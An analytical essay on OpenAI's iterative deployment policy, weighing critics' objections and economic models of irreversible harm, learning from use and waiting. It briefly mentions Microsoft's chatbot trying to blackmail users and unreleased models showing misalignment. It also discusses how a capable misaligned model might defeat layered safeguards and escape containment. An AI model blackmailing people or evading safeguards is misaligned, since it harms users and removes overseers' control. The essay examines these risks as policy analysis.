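In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares (2023) published his notes beside the draft and final wording, leaving out some passages at Altman's request. He mainly objected to the idea that releasing weak systems helps with "one shot" problems. He expected sharp changes largely regardless of whether a company deployed continuously, and he thought that early AGIs might be able to gain a decisive advantage over the whole world, which practice with chatbots would do little to prepare anyone for.

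Several passages Soares commented on changed before publication. The draft aimed to "avoid" a one-shot scenario, while the final essay aims to "minimize" them. This is a real concession, because it allows that some may remain. The draft also said that OpenAI would significantly change "our plans" if the balance shifted. Soares found this too vague and asked for more detail. The published version refers to "our plans around continuous deployment", which is more specific but no longer clearly covers training.

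Altman cut a phrase from the essay about learning "as much as we can from our deployments" after Soares pointed out that researchers can also learn by studying how existing models work internally. The cut matters little, because Altman still wrote elsewhere in the essay that OpenAI has to learn by deploying. Soares had also warned that capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and that if the ratio between them stayed about the same, "we die". Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, but he didn't specify by how much or what OpenAI would do if it fell.

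Other people also reviewed the draft, so Soares may not have caused all these changes. He thought Altman had reworded sentences to accommodate more points of view but had not changed his mind on the important disagreements. The text supports this, since it kept the same method even though its aim became more modest.

The best reply to Soares is that he assumes the sudden jump that would make practice useless. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of Altman's essay, several participants thought such a jump implausible, and one put its probability at 1 to 5 per cent. If progress is gradual, each system resembles the last and experience carries over. Another participant had some sympathy for Altman's approach even on Soares's terms, arguing that if humanity is in danger because it cannot learn from its mistakes in the usual way, looking for a way to learn from them may be more sensible than trying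 to solve the whole problem from first principles.

That reply is reasonable but incomplete. A 5 per cent chance of an irrecoverable disaster would still call for a separate plan, and Altman expected rapid change near the end. Soares's point about other ways of learning is also stronger than the cut suggests. Researchers can study the inner workings of a model that the company never releases, but they cannot learn this way how millions of strangers would misuse it. Public release is therefore much better justified as a way to learn about misuse than as a way to learn whether a future superintelligence would be aligned.

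### Alexander on lost time and missing triggers

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's essay to an oil company's promise to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a company might be sincere, but it would be making the problem worse in the meantime. In his view, OpenAI's releases "burn timeline" by speeding up AI development, which leaves researchers less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. That time can't be recovered, so losing it is an irreversible harm of release even if the chatbots themselves are harmless.

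Alexander noted, for example, that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The change is also poor evidence of OpenAI's effect, because the forecasters may have realised that AI was already advancing faster than they had thought.

Alexander's more damaging criticism is that OpenAI's behaviour did not match the essay. If the purpose of gradual release is to let people adapt, a company should release one system, wait until society has adjusted and researchers have learned what they can, and only then release another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was already preparing GPT-4. Testing of GPT-4 had begun in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

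OpenAI could answer that it can apply technical lessons quickly. It used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to make fewer false statements, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the previous model on OpenAI's internal tests of avoiding false claims. But Altman had also promised time for institutions to adapt and for governments to regulate, and few legislatures can do much in the four months between the two releases.

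Alexander set out three longer arguments that he guessed lay behind OpenAI's position. One was the compute overhang, and another was that a careful company should build a lead now and use it later, when researchers can study systems that are actually dangerous. He doubted that such a lead would last, since competitors had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months.

Alexander's third argument is that a frightening but limited accident, such as an AI killing a few people with a drone, might persuade governments to act while there was still time. In this argument, irreversible harm is useful as a warning, but only if people heed it. He observed that when Microsoft's chatbot tried to blackmail users, nobody was harmed and everyone laughed it off.

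Faster AI progress that takes away years of preparation now but adds years close to the danger is worthwhile if the years gained, multiplied by their value relative to present years, exceed the years lost. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quoted an example from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Altman had thanked for reviewing the essay. In it, losing one year and regaining half a year balances out if later years are twice as valuable. At that ratio, making up for the twelve years in Alexander's illustration would require six extra years near the end. Christiano thought later years were worth much more than present ones, but he judged that AI progress had probably shifted from net beneficial to net harmful around the time of GPT-3.

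Alexander also complained that OpenAI promised to be cautious later without saying what would trigger that caution. OpenAI's Charter, an earlier statement of principles, had come closer to naming a trigger. It committed the company to stop competing with a responsible project that came close to AGI first, typically if that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander welcomed this but asked who would estimate the chance, who would decide what counts as AGI, and who would judge whether the other project was responsible. He urged OpenAI to publish firmer plans so that it could not change its criteria later.

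Altman had called for public standards on when to stop training a system, release it or withdraw it, but OpenAI's plan did not set any. The best defence of this omission is that OpenAI did not yet know what to measure. It had been wrong about the importance of scale and about openness, and a precise threshold for the wrong danger could give false comfort while a different one grew. This is a good reason not to set a threshold in 2023, but it does not excuse the lack of a procedure. OpenAI could have set a date for reviewing the balance, named the reviewers and promised to publish their reasons without knowing which danger would come first.

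## From 2023: Economic models of deploying to learn and of waiting

In his 2023 essay, Altman did not specify how bad the downsides of deployment would have to become to outweigh what OpenAI learned from it. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, first about forests and, since 2023, about AI. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into their models, so the models cannot determine whether a particular release is wise, but they show what the answer depends on.

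### The option value of waiting

Suppose a government must decide whether to clear a forest for farming. It knows roughly what the land would produce, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as a plant with medical uses. Clearing the forest is irreversible. If the government waits, it may find out what the forest is worth, and it can still clear it later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that being able to decide later has a value of its own. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from delaying an irreversible choice until the decision-maker knows more.

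The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for such a forest. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200, an analyst who has to commit now compares 200 with the average value of keeping the forest for good, (320 + 60) ÷ 2 = 190, and recommends clearing it. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, which is worth (320 + 140) ÷ 2 = 230. The option value is 30, the difference between 230 and the 200 from clearing the forest today.

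Henry applied this reasoning to a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that people in a laboratory experiment took less irreversible positions when they expected more information, much as Henry's theory predicts.

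Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something and remains free to act on it. If the government would learn nothing about the forest, waiting is worth 190 and the government should clear the land now. Arrow and Fisher also thought an irreversible act could be right if its benefits outweighed the lost freedom, so the government should clear the forest today if doing so were worth 240.

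All this assumes that people gain knowledge whether or not anyone clears the forest. Other economists objected in the 1980s that people can sometimes gain it only through development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "dependent learning" and agreed that it strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, finds out whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling exploratory wells, whereas biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. Economists writing about AI four decades later disagreed over much the same distinction.

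### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, published in July 2023, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They assume that the new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage. Some sectors may also be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to roll back ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed students' learning.

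In the model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and society learns this at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, but thought it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread.

Under these assumptions, a sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the chance of getting stuck that year multiplied by the total loss from being stuck. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 per cent, a disaster that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The chance that a sector using the technology gets stuck in the first year is therefore about 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a sector should switch only if its yearly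 gain is more than 0.5 per cent of the total loss. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen has fallen to about 8 per cent, and the required yearly gain has fallen to about 0.2 per cent of the total loss.

Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, their formula implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors should be using it after 20 years, but nearly all of them after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

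In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limited this last result to cases where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. They also acknowledged great uncertainty about the values in the model, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. For example, they had set the chance of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms.

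They also found that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order. Social media companies might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if the result is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use according to the damage that companies would not bear, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

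### If knowledge comes from use

The economist Joshua Gans replied that regulators may have to let people use AI to find out what harm it does. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty at full adoption.

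Suppose that full use of AI yields 10 in each of two periods, that harmful AI would also do 40 of damage per period, and that the chance of AI being harmful is 30 per cent. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, so a regulator who ignored learning would reject it. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can stop before the second period if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the whole plan is worth −2 + 7 = 5, compared with zero for never adopting AI.

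The best policy changes if the regulator cannot reverse adoption. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the regulator should allow no use of AI. With a 20 per cent chance, AI looks worthwhile from the start, but the regulator should begin at two-thirds of full use so that less of the economy is stuck with AI if it proves harmful. With a 26 per cent chance, AI looks slightly worse than no AI, but it is worth starting at a little under half of full use to learn more about the harm.

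Gans compares these choices with what the regulator would do if it could never learn. "Optimistic" here means that AI looks worth adopting given present beliefs.

| Source of knowledge | Effect on early adoption if the regulator can reverse it | Effect if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Faster | Slower if optimistic; can be faster if pessimistic |
| Time or laboratory research | None | Slower if optimistic; none if pessimistic |

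Gans notes that the models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether the rate of learning depends on the rate of use. They differ much less when adoption is irreversible. If AI also looks promising, the best policy in both models is to start more slowly than a regulator would if it could learn nothing. Gans's reply therefore doesn't support rapid release in general.

"Reversible" also has a narrow meaning in this debate. In Gans's model, it means only that a deployment can be rolled back, so the damage of 40 from the first period remains. That damage can include a death, but the model treats a permanent loss the same as one of equal size that money could compensate for.

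In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) also called for institutional and infrastructure reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. Such reforms would help under either theory of learning, because what regulators learn is more useful if they can still act on it.

### A worked example

A simpler example, with invented numbers, compares full release, waiting and a pilot. Suppose there are two periods and full use of an AI system yields a benefit of 10 in each. The system has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case full use causes a permanent loss of 100. The developer stops once it knows of the danger. To keep the arithmetic simple, a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

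| Choice in the first period | Arithmetic | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0.8 × (10 + 10) + 0.2 × (10 − 100) | −2 |
| Waiting, if research then settles whether the system is dangerous | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Waiting, if nobody learns anything | Releasing later would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so the developer never does | 0 |
| Pilot at 5 per cent scale that reveals any danger | 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 | 7.5 |
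| Pilot that reveals any danger but causes the whole loss | 0.5 − 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 | −11.5 |

The pilot yields 5 per cent of 10, or 0.5. It also has a 0.2 chance of causing 5 per cent of the full loss, which is an average loss of 1. The developer then releases the system fully if it is safe, which adds 8 on average.

If research has a probability q of settling the question without any deployment, waiting is worth 8q. The pilot is worth 7.5, so it is better whenever q is below 0.9375. Research would have to be almost certain to find the answer before waiting became the better choice, because the pilot adds only 0.5 in expected losses and provides information worth up to 8. This result strongly favors deploying to learn and explains much of the policy's appeal.

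*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to install AI for their own use. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari, an investor, also finds that rapid progress can justify more pilots and fewer full commitments, because a system installed today may soon be out of date. But the irreversible loss in his model is the company's own spending, and he does not count harm to anyone else.

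The worked example also favours the pilot by assuming that a small trial always reveals the danger. A pilot without incidents is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused one, and in Gans's model a trial at 5 per cent scale would have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the danger. If nothing went wrong, the probability of danger would fall from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent, which is still far too high for a full release. The developer would have learned almost nothing, and the pilot would be worth −0.5. Even if the trial revealed the danger nine times out of ten, its value would drop from 7.5 to 5.7, and waiting would be better once the chance of learning from research exceeded about 71 per cent.

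### When deploying to learn is justified

The example suggests that deploying to learn makes sense only when the harm scales with exposure, the lesson can't be learned without deploying, and someone acts on the lesson.

Harm scales with exposure when a system that reaches 5 per cent of its eventual users does roughly 5 per cent of the damage. The match need not be exact, because in the example the pilot is still better than never releasing the system as long as it causes a loss of less than 42.5 out of a possible 100. Spam and ordinary bad advice probably meet this condition. A system that can copy itself to other computers or a model with open weights may not, because even a small release can be impossible to recall.

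*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds a similar limit in machine learning. It describes a program that decides, case by case, whether to act or abstain when actions can turn out arbitrarily badly. The paper proves that a single careless trial on unfamiliar cases can have an infinite expected loss. If every case is very unfamiliar, the program cannot explore cautiously, and its best policy is never to act.

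A learner whose errors may be irreparable can get help from a mentor, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, it must keep consulting the mentor or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only if the mentor's behaviour is of a kind that ordinary methods can learn. It is unclear who could mentor the most dangerous AI systems, since nobody has yet run such a system safely.

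Whether the second condition holds depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory research works well when the laboratory resembles the outside world, as it often does for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people adapt. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. OpenAI had to see GPT-3 in real use to discover how people would misuse it, but most of what it learned about GPT-2 came from experiments.

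An AI company also has to ask how much it needs to deploy in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann made this point about land, arguing that even if only development can provide the information, developing a small amount may be enough. Once a chatbot's early users have revealed nearly everything the company can learn, the company may still have good commercial reasons to expand, but it cannot justify the expansion by what it learns.

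Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use and learning from waiting in a single model, and note that some side effects appear only after enough time. If a system slowly weakens its users' skills, a company cannot discover this in a month by enrolling more people. A developer that releases a new model every few months could therefore learn a lot about harms that appear quickly but very little about slow ones.

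*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with an equally long one later, counting the danger that continues during the pause. The early pause is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully to later systems. A later pause is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early lessons would have gone out of date. This is awkward for advocates of iterative deployment, whose argument relies on lessons carrying over. If lessons carry over well, the case for moving quickly to stronger systems to learn from is weaker.

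The third condition is that someone acts on the lesson. In the worked example, the developer always stops when the pilot reveals danger. If it went ahead anyway, it would gain 10 but cause a loss of 100, a net loss of 90. Since the system is dangerous with probability 0.2, always ignoring warnings would reduce the pilot's expected value by 18, from 7.5 to −10.5. If the developer would ignore a warning more than about 42 per cent of the time, it would be better never to release the system.

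Stopping must also be possible, and that depends partly on whether anyone has prepared an alternative. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, developers may have taken one kind of AI so far that switching to a safer kind is difficult or impossible. He recommends funding research into several kinds in advance.

Companies may not have good reasons to run pilots properly. Suppose the developer in the example keeps all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the losses. Full deployment is then worth 16 to the company, although it is worth −2 to society, while the pilot is worth only 8.4 to the company. The company would rather skip the pilot here unless it bears at least half of the loss. This illustrates Acemoglu and Lensman's point about companies, which holds even though the developer in the example stops as soon as it knows of the danger.

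Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a legal speed limit for this problem. A regulator limits how far a company may have scaled up a technology by each date, and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives from use or from the passage of time. The company can always go more slowly. In their model, the company cares less than society does about harm or gains more from success, and it may know more than the regulator. If such a company still chooses to stay below the limit, society benefits from its caution too. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In practice, the regulator would still need good enough information to set the limit and the power to enforce it.

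### Who bears the loss

Expected values add up gains and losses no matter who receives them. In the worked example, waiting never harms anyone through use of the system, because the developer releases it only if research shows that it is safe. The pilot exposes some people to a one-in-five chance of sharing in a permanent loss. If research has a 90 per cent chance of settling whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 7.2, which is 0.3 less than the pilot. The benefits behind that small difference may go largely to the company and to later users, while the people in the pilot, and anyone else it affects, bear the loss.

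A defender can fairly reply that waiting also harms people. If the system would help doctors diagnose a fatal disease, some patients will die because of the delay, and their deaths are as permanent as any the pilot causes. The OECD similarly notes that in climate policy, governments cannot recover money they spend too early, but they also cannot undo the warming that occurs while they wait. The calculation can count the patients' lives among the benefits of release, but it cannot show whether it is fair to put one group at risk for the sake of another.

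Consent could justify some of that risk. People who know that a system has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous can decide whether to try it, and a developer can limit its pilot to informed adults. But someone who uses a finished product to plan a meal or talk through a bad week has not obviously agreed to take part in an experiment, and someone whom a fraudster targets with that product has not been asked. In Gans's model, a single planner chooses for everyone, so the model cannot distinguish a pilot on willing participants from one on people who do not know they are in it.

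## March 2025: OpenAI says progress towards AGI is continuous

In the first week of March 2025, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the principles behind its safety work. Altman's 2023 essay had defended gradual release largely because experts predict badly and society needs time to adapt. The new statement also relied on the claim that progress towards AGI is continuous. OpenAI wrote that it "used to view" AGI as a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

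Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in the 2023 plan. In 2025, OpenAI did not repeat his warning that change could be rapid in the final stages. This omission is significant because lessons from earlier systems are least likely to apply to those stages.

### From continuity to deployment

OpenAI wrote that if progress towards AGI is discontinuous, developers can only practise for its arrival by treating today's weak systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that people had seen the release of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

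If AI systems change gradually, studying the current one should help with the next. But a company can study a model without releasing it publicly, as OpenAI and its partners did with the full version of GPT-2. To justify public release, OpenAI also has to show that some lessons come only from real use and that the harm done while learning them is acceptable. It argued for the first point, writing that it must test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. On whether the harm is acceptable, it promised only "continuous calibration of risks and benefits".

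OpenAI proposed to anticipate risks as well as learn by trial and error. It wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure test environments even when nobody has observed it in real use. OpenAI therefore accepted that, for some dangers, the first evidence should not come from a public release.

### The harms named in 2023 and 2025

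OpenAI sorted the possible failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. It wrote that each carries risks ranging from harm to one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". This acknowledged irreversible harm more clearly than anything in the 2023 plan. But OpenAI mentioned permanence only at the top of a scale that otherwise measures size, so a user's death would rank lowest even though it is just as irrecoverable.

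| Harm | 2023 plan | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious actors | Censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda, scams, and malicious actors causing harm "at a new scale" |
| AI acting against human intentions | Drastic accidents; a misaligned superintelligence | Unintended consequences, influence over people, weaker human control |
| Disruption | Social and economic disruption, including lost jobs | Social tensions, inequality, shifts in values and norms |
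| Authoritarian power | An autocracy with a decisive lead in superintelligence | Authoritarian regimes pulling ahead of democratic ones |
| An unsafe race | Named as a possible downside of deployment | Not named |
| AI accelerating its own progress | Named | Not named |
| Harm to one person | Not named | Named as the low end of the range |
| Permanent harm to humanity | Implied by "existential" | "Irrecoverable loss of human thriving" |

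The later text doesn't mention an unsafe race. The closest it comes is the worry about authoritarian regimes. A developer who fears an unsafe race has a reason to slow down or cooperate with rivals, whereas one who fears that an authoritarian state will get ahead may have a reason to speed up. In 2023 Altman had also listed the race as a drawback of deployment itself, and leaving it out makes it easier to conclude that deployment aids safety.

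OpenAI wrote that some disruption is inseparable from progress, that some may be unavoidable, and that societies will have to decide democratically about the trade-offs. This is reasonable for disruption that people can later correct. But a society can only decide whether to accept a permanent loss before it happens, so it would need to know about the danger before the release that might cause it.

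### Models that OpenAI might not release widely

OpenAI conceded that a future model's risks might become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It said it would then work on reducing those risks. Meanwhile, it might test the model in secure settings, confine it to constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or withhold it and release only technologies it had developed. If a model could design both vaccines and dangerous viruses, for example, OpenAI might publish a vaccine's design and keep the model private.

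This is more specific than the 2023 promise to change plans if the balance of benefits and downsides shifted. OpenAI had also become more careful about open weights. In 2023 Altman listed open-sourcing as one way to promote the use of AI, but in 2025 OpenAI wrote that anyone sharing a capable model's weights should consider how a malicious party could modify it. OpenAI still set no threshold in the statement for restricting a model and left such decisions to the Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous capabilities.

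Restricted access is OpenAI's best answer here to irreversible harm, because it limits exposure before anyone is hurt. But OpenAI acknowledged that it also limits learning. A group of trusted biologists will not show a developer how fraudsters or terrorists would use the same model, so for the most dangerous models OpenAI would have to do without much of the public experience that it credits with making systems safer. Restricting customers also does little about dangers inside the company. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to let it keep using a model that it knows to be misaligned, as long as it does so under tight controls.

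### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the caution that would be appropriate if AGI were going to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected on X on 5 March. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* quotes his view that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said this approach did not depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

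The evidence from 2019 mostly supports him. OpenAI said at the time that it made its decision because of "concerns about malicious applications", and it assessed the risks between releases much as an advocate of iterative deployment would today. OpenAI does have some basis for describing GPT-2 as practice, because it had called the decision an experiment and completed the staged release partly to give the field a full test case. But developers have reason to practise for more powerful systems whether they arrive suddenly or gradually.

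OpenAI soon changed the disputed passage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted an earlier version that had the phrases "disproportionate to their apparent power", describing OpenAI's level of caution, and "we didn't release the model". The current version has "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and "we initially didn't release the model". Brundage put "disproportionate" in quotation marks in his posts, but TechCrunch's report on them already had the new wording, as did Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, published in Fortune on 7 March. OpenAI therefore probably made the change between 5 and 7 March.

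Adding "initially" corrected a misleading account, since OpenAI eventually released the whole model. "Outsized" is a little milder than "disproportionate", but Brundage's main complaint still applied, because OpenAI still attributed its caution to a view of AGI it had since abandoned.

Brundage conceded that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have been fine, but he denied that this made it a responsible choice given what OpenAI knew then. If a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, a delay to guard against it will look unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20. A company that treats each of those delays as a mistake will stop delaying, and will be unprepared when a danger is real.

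He also thought OpenAI was trying to shift the burden of proof, so that people who raise concerns seem alarmist and need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts. Such a standard would be especially bad for irreversible harms, because overwhelming evidence may come only after the harm has happened. OpenAI did not state this standard, though, and its advice to act before risks fully materialise suggests the opposite. Brundage was inferring an attitude from how one-sided the passage about GPT-2 was. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

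Excessive caution can also do lasting harm. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes a warning by Jack Clark, Brundage's former colleague, that governments rarely give back powers once they have them: "Policy is a ratchet". A law passed to prevent an imagined danger may therefore stay in force after people learn that the danger wasn't real. This is a fair objection to hasty legislation, but it doesn't apply well to the delayed release of GPT-2, because OpenAI imposed the delay on itself and ended it after nine months.

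### How large the steps are

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI worked this way, since some of its systems could differ significantly from those it had deployed before.

Even if progress is continuous, a new model can be a large step up from the last one if the developer waits long enough between releases. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it rises about 19 per cent between monthly releases and eightfold between yearly ones.

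OpenAI could answer Trager by releasing models more often, or by giving intermediate versions to small groups. Frequent releases make each step smaller but leave less time to find slow-acting harms. Releasing to small groups would avoid some of this problem. Nolan noted that OpenAI's statement did not mention staged deployment. The options for restricted access resemble staged deployment, but OpenAI reserved them for models with unacceptable risks. Trager also thought OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than its earlier ones.

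Mowshowitz's objection is about what he calls phase changes, when existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. Several OpenAI releases, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, felt to him like jumps that might have opened up new kinds of use, though he does not expect AI to go instantly from being of little use to improving itself.

A smooth trend can contain such jumps. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, observes that a model's overall performance improves predictably with scale while its specific capabilities remain hard to predict. This could happen if, for example, a cyberattack requires 100 correct steps in a row, with no second tries. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete the attack about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it would succeed 37 per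 cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Testers who measured only the whole attack would see almost no successes until the model had become dangerous, though they could get earlier warning by measuring the individual steps.

A defender can reply that society absorbed every release on Mowshowitz's list and that OpenAI learned from them. Mowshowitz largely agrees about the past, and in 2025 he still supported iterative deployment with proper precautions. He worries that alignment methods may stop working at about the same time as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both. The first such failure might then be impossible to undo.

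OpenAI's main protection against a failed safeguard is to stack several, so that an incident occurs only if all of them fail. Four safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail once in 10,000 cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. Mowshowitz expects a highly capable misaligned model to be closer to the second case, because the skills that defeat one safeguard would mostly defeat the others. He accepts that layers help more against ordinary misuse and strange but non-malicious errors. Layered protection may therefore be weakest against the failures that are hardest to reverse.

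He concludes that releasing models step by step works well only if the developer also uses the experience to judge when to stop. OpenAI later held back without a public failure. In August 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Altman had said the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

Mowshowitz also thinks a developer can deploy more aggressively if it keeps a model on its own servers, because it has better options when something goes wrong. He overlooks this difference between hosting and publishing a model when he praises GPT-2's staged release for testing the danger while OpenAI could still turn the model off. OpenAI could do that only with the versions it had not yet published.

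### Continuous does not mean slow

On 31 March the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Harlan Stewart's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), in a series whose posts represent only their individual authors' views. Stewart pointed out that forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend people would have extrapolated from past data. Such a trend can be very steep. OpenAI itself expected a world with AGI to differ more from today's world than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. Stewart argued that being able to predict such a change does not by itself make it safe.

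Stewart took OpenAI to be predicting centuries of change within a few years. OpenAI had written only that the transformation would start within a few years, and did not say how long it would take. If 500 years of change took 50 years, each calendar year would bring a decade's worth. If it took ten years, each would bring half a century's worth, and a parliament that needed two years to pass a law would see a century's worth of change in that time. Iterative deployment is much more plausible at the slower pace, so OpenAI's argument depends more on the speed of change than on its continuity.

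Stewart also objected to how OpenAI responds to uncertainty. OpenAI wrote that it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Stewart replied that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing extinction, and that they can be scientific without running an experiment that may kill everyone. Stewart compared OpenAI's language to a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, which cited scientific uncertainty about the harms of smoking and global warming respectively.

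The comparison is partly unfair, because those advertisements played down the harm, whereas OpenAI acknowledged the possibility of an irrecoverable loss. The word "just" also leaves room for theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply more forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They object that their critics' predictions of catastrophe cannot be tested. Being untestable is a serious weakness in a theory, since a claim that fits any outcome gives a developer little guidance. But some claims about irreversible harm are hard to test because the decisive test would cause the harm. Researchers can look for weaker evidence in safe conditions, and a developer should not treat the lack of a decisive test as evidence of safety.

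Stewart's most important objection is to OpenAI's plan for the final steps. OpenAI hopes to use increasingly intelligent AI to help align superintelligence, and admits that this is "not yet proven". Stewart notes that a system capable of solving the problem might also be capable of causing a global catastrophe, and that nobody knows which ability will come first or how far apart they will be. If the ability to cause a catastrophe comes first, continuity means only that developers will approach it in small steps. OpenAI had already said that evidence from more capable systems could change its approach, but that evidence will help only if it arrives before the catastrophe.

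For autonomous systems that may copy themselves or run outside a company's servers, OpenAI proposed remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes. Stewart recalled that in 2015 Altman suggested keeping development on isolated computers but was "not very optimistic" that this would work for anything except accidental errors. OpenAI may have good reasons to be more confident a decade later, but it did not give them. Without containment that works, it may be impossible to roll these systems back.

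### Experimenting on the public

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, told Fortune that gradual release may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public" and thought no other industry would be allowed to do it.

Chaudhry's claim about other industries is too strong, as the examples of medicines and cars show, and OpenAI can also say that it tests models before release. But a drug company has to persuade a regulator that its product is safe enough to sell, whereas OpenAI largely decided for itself whether its models were safe enough to release. Chaudhry's objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about who authorises the experiment than as an argument against learning from use.

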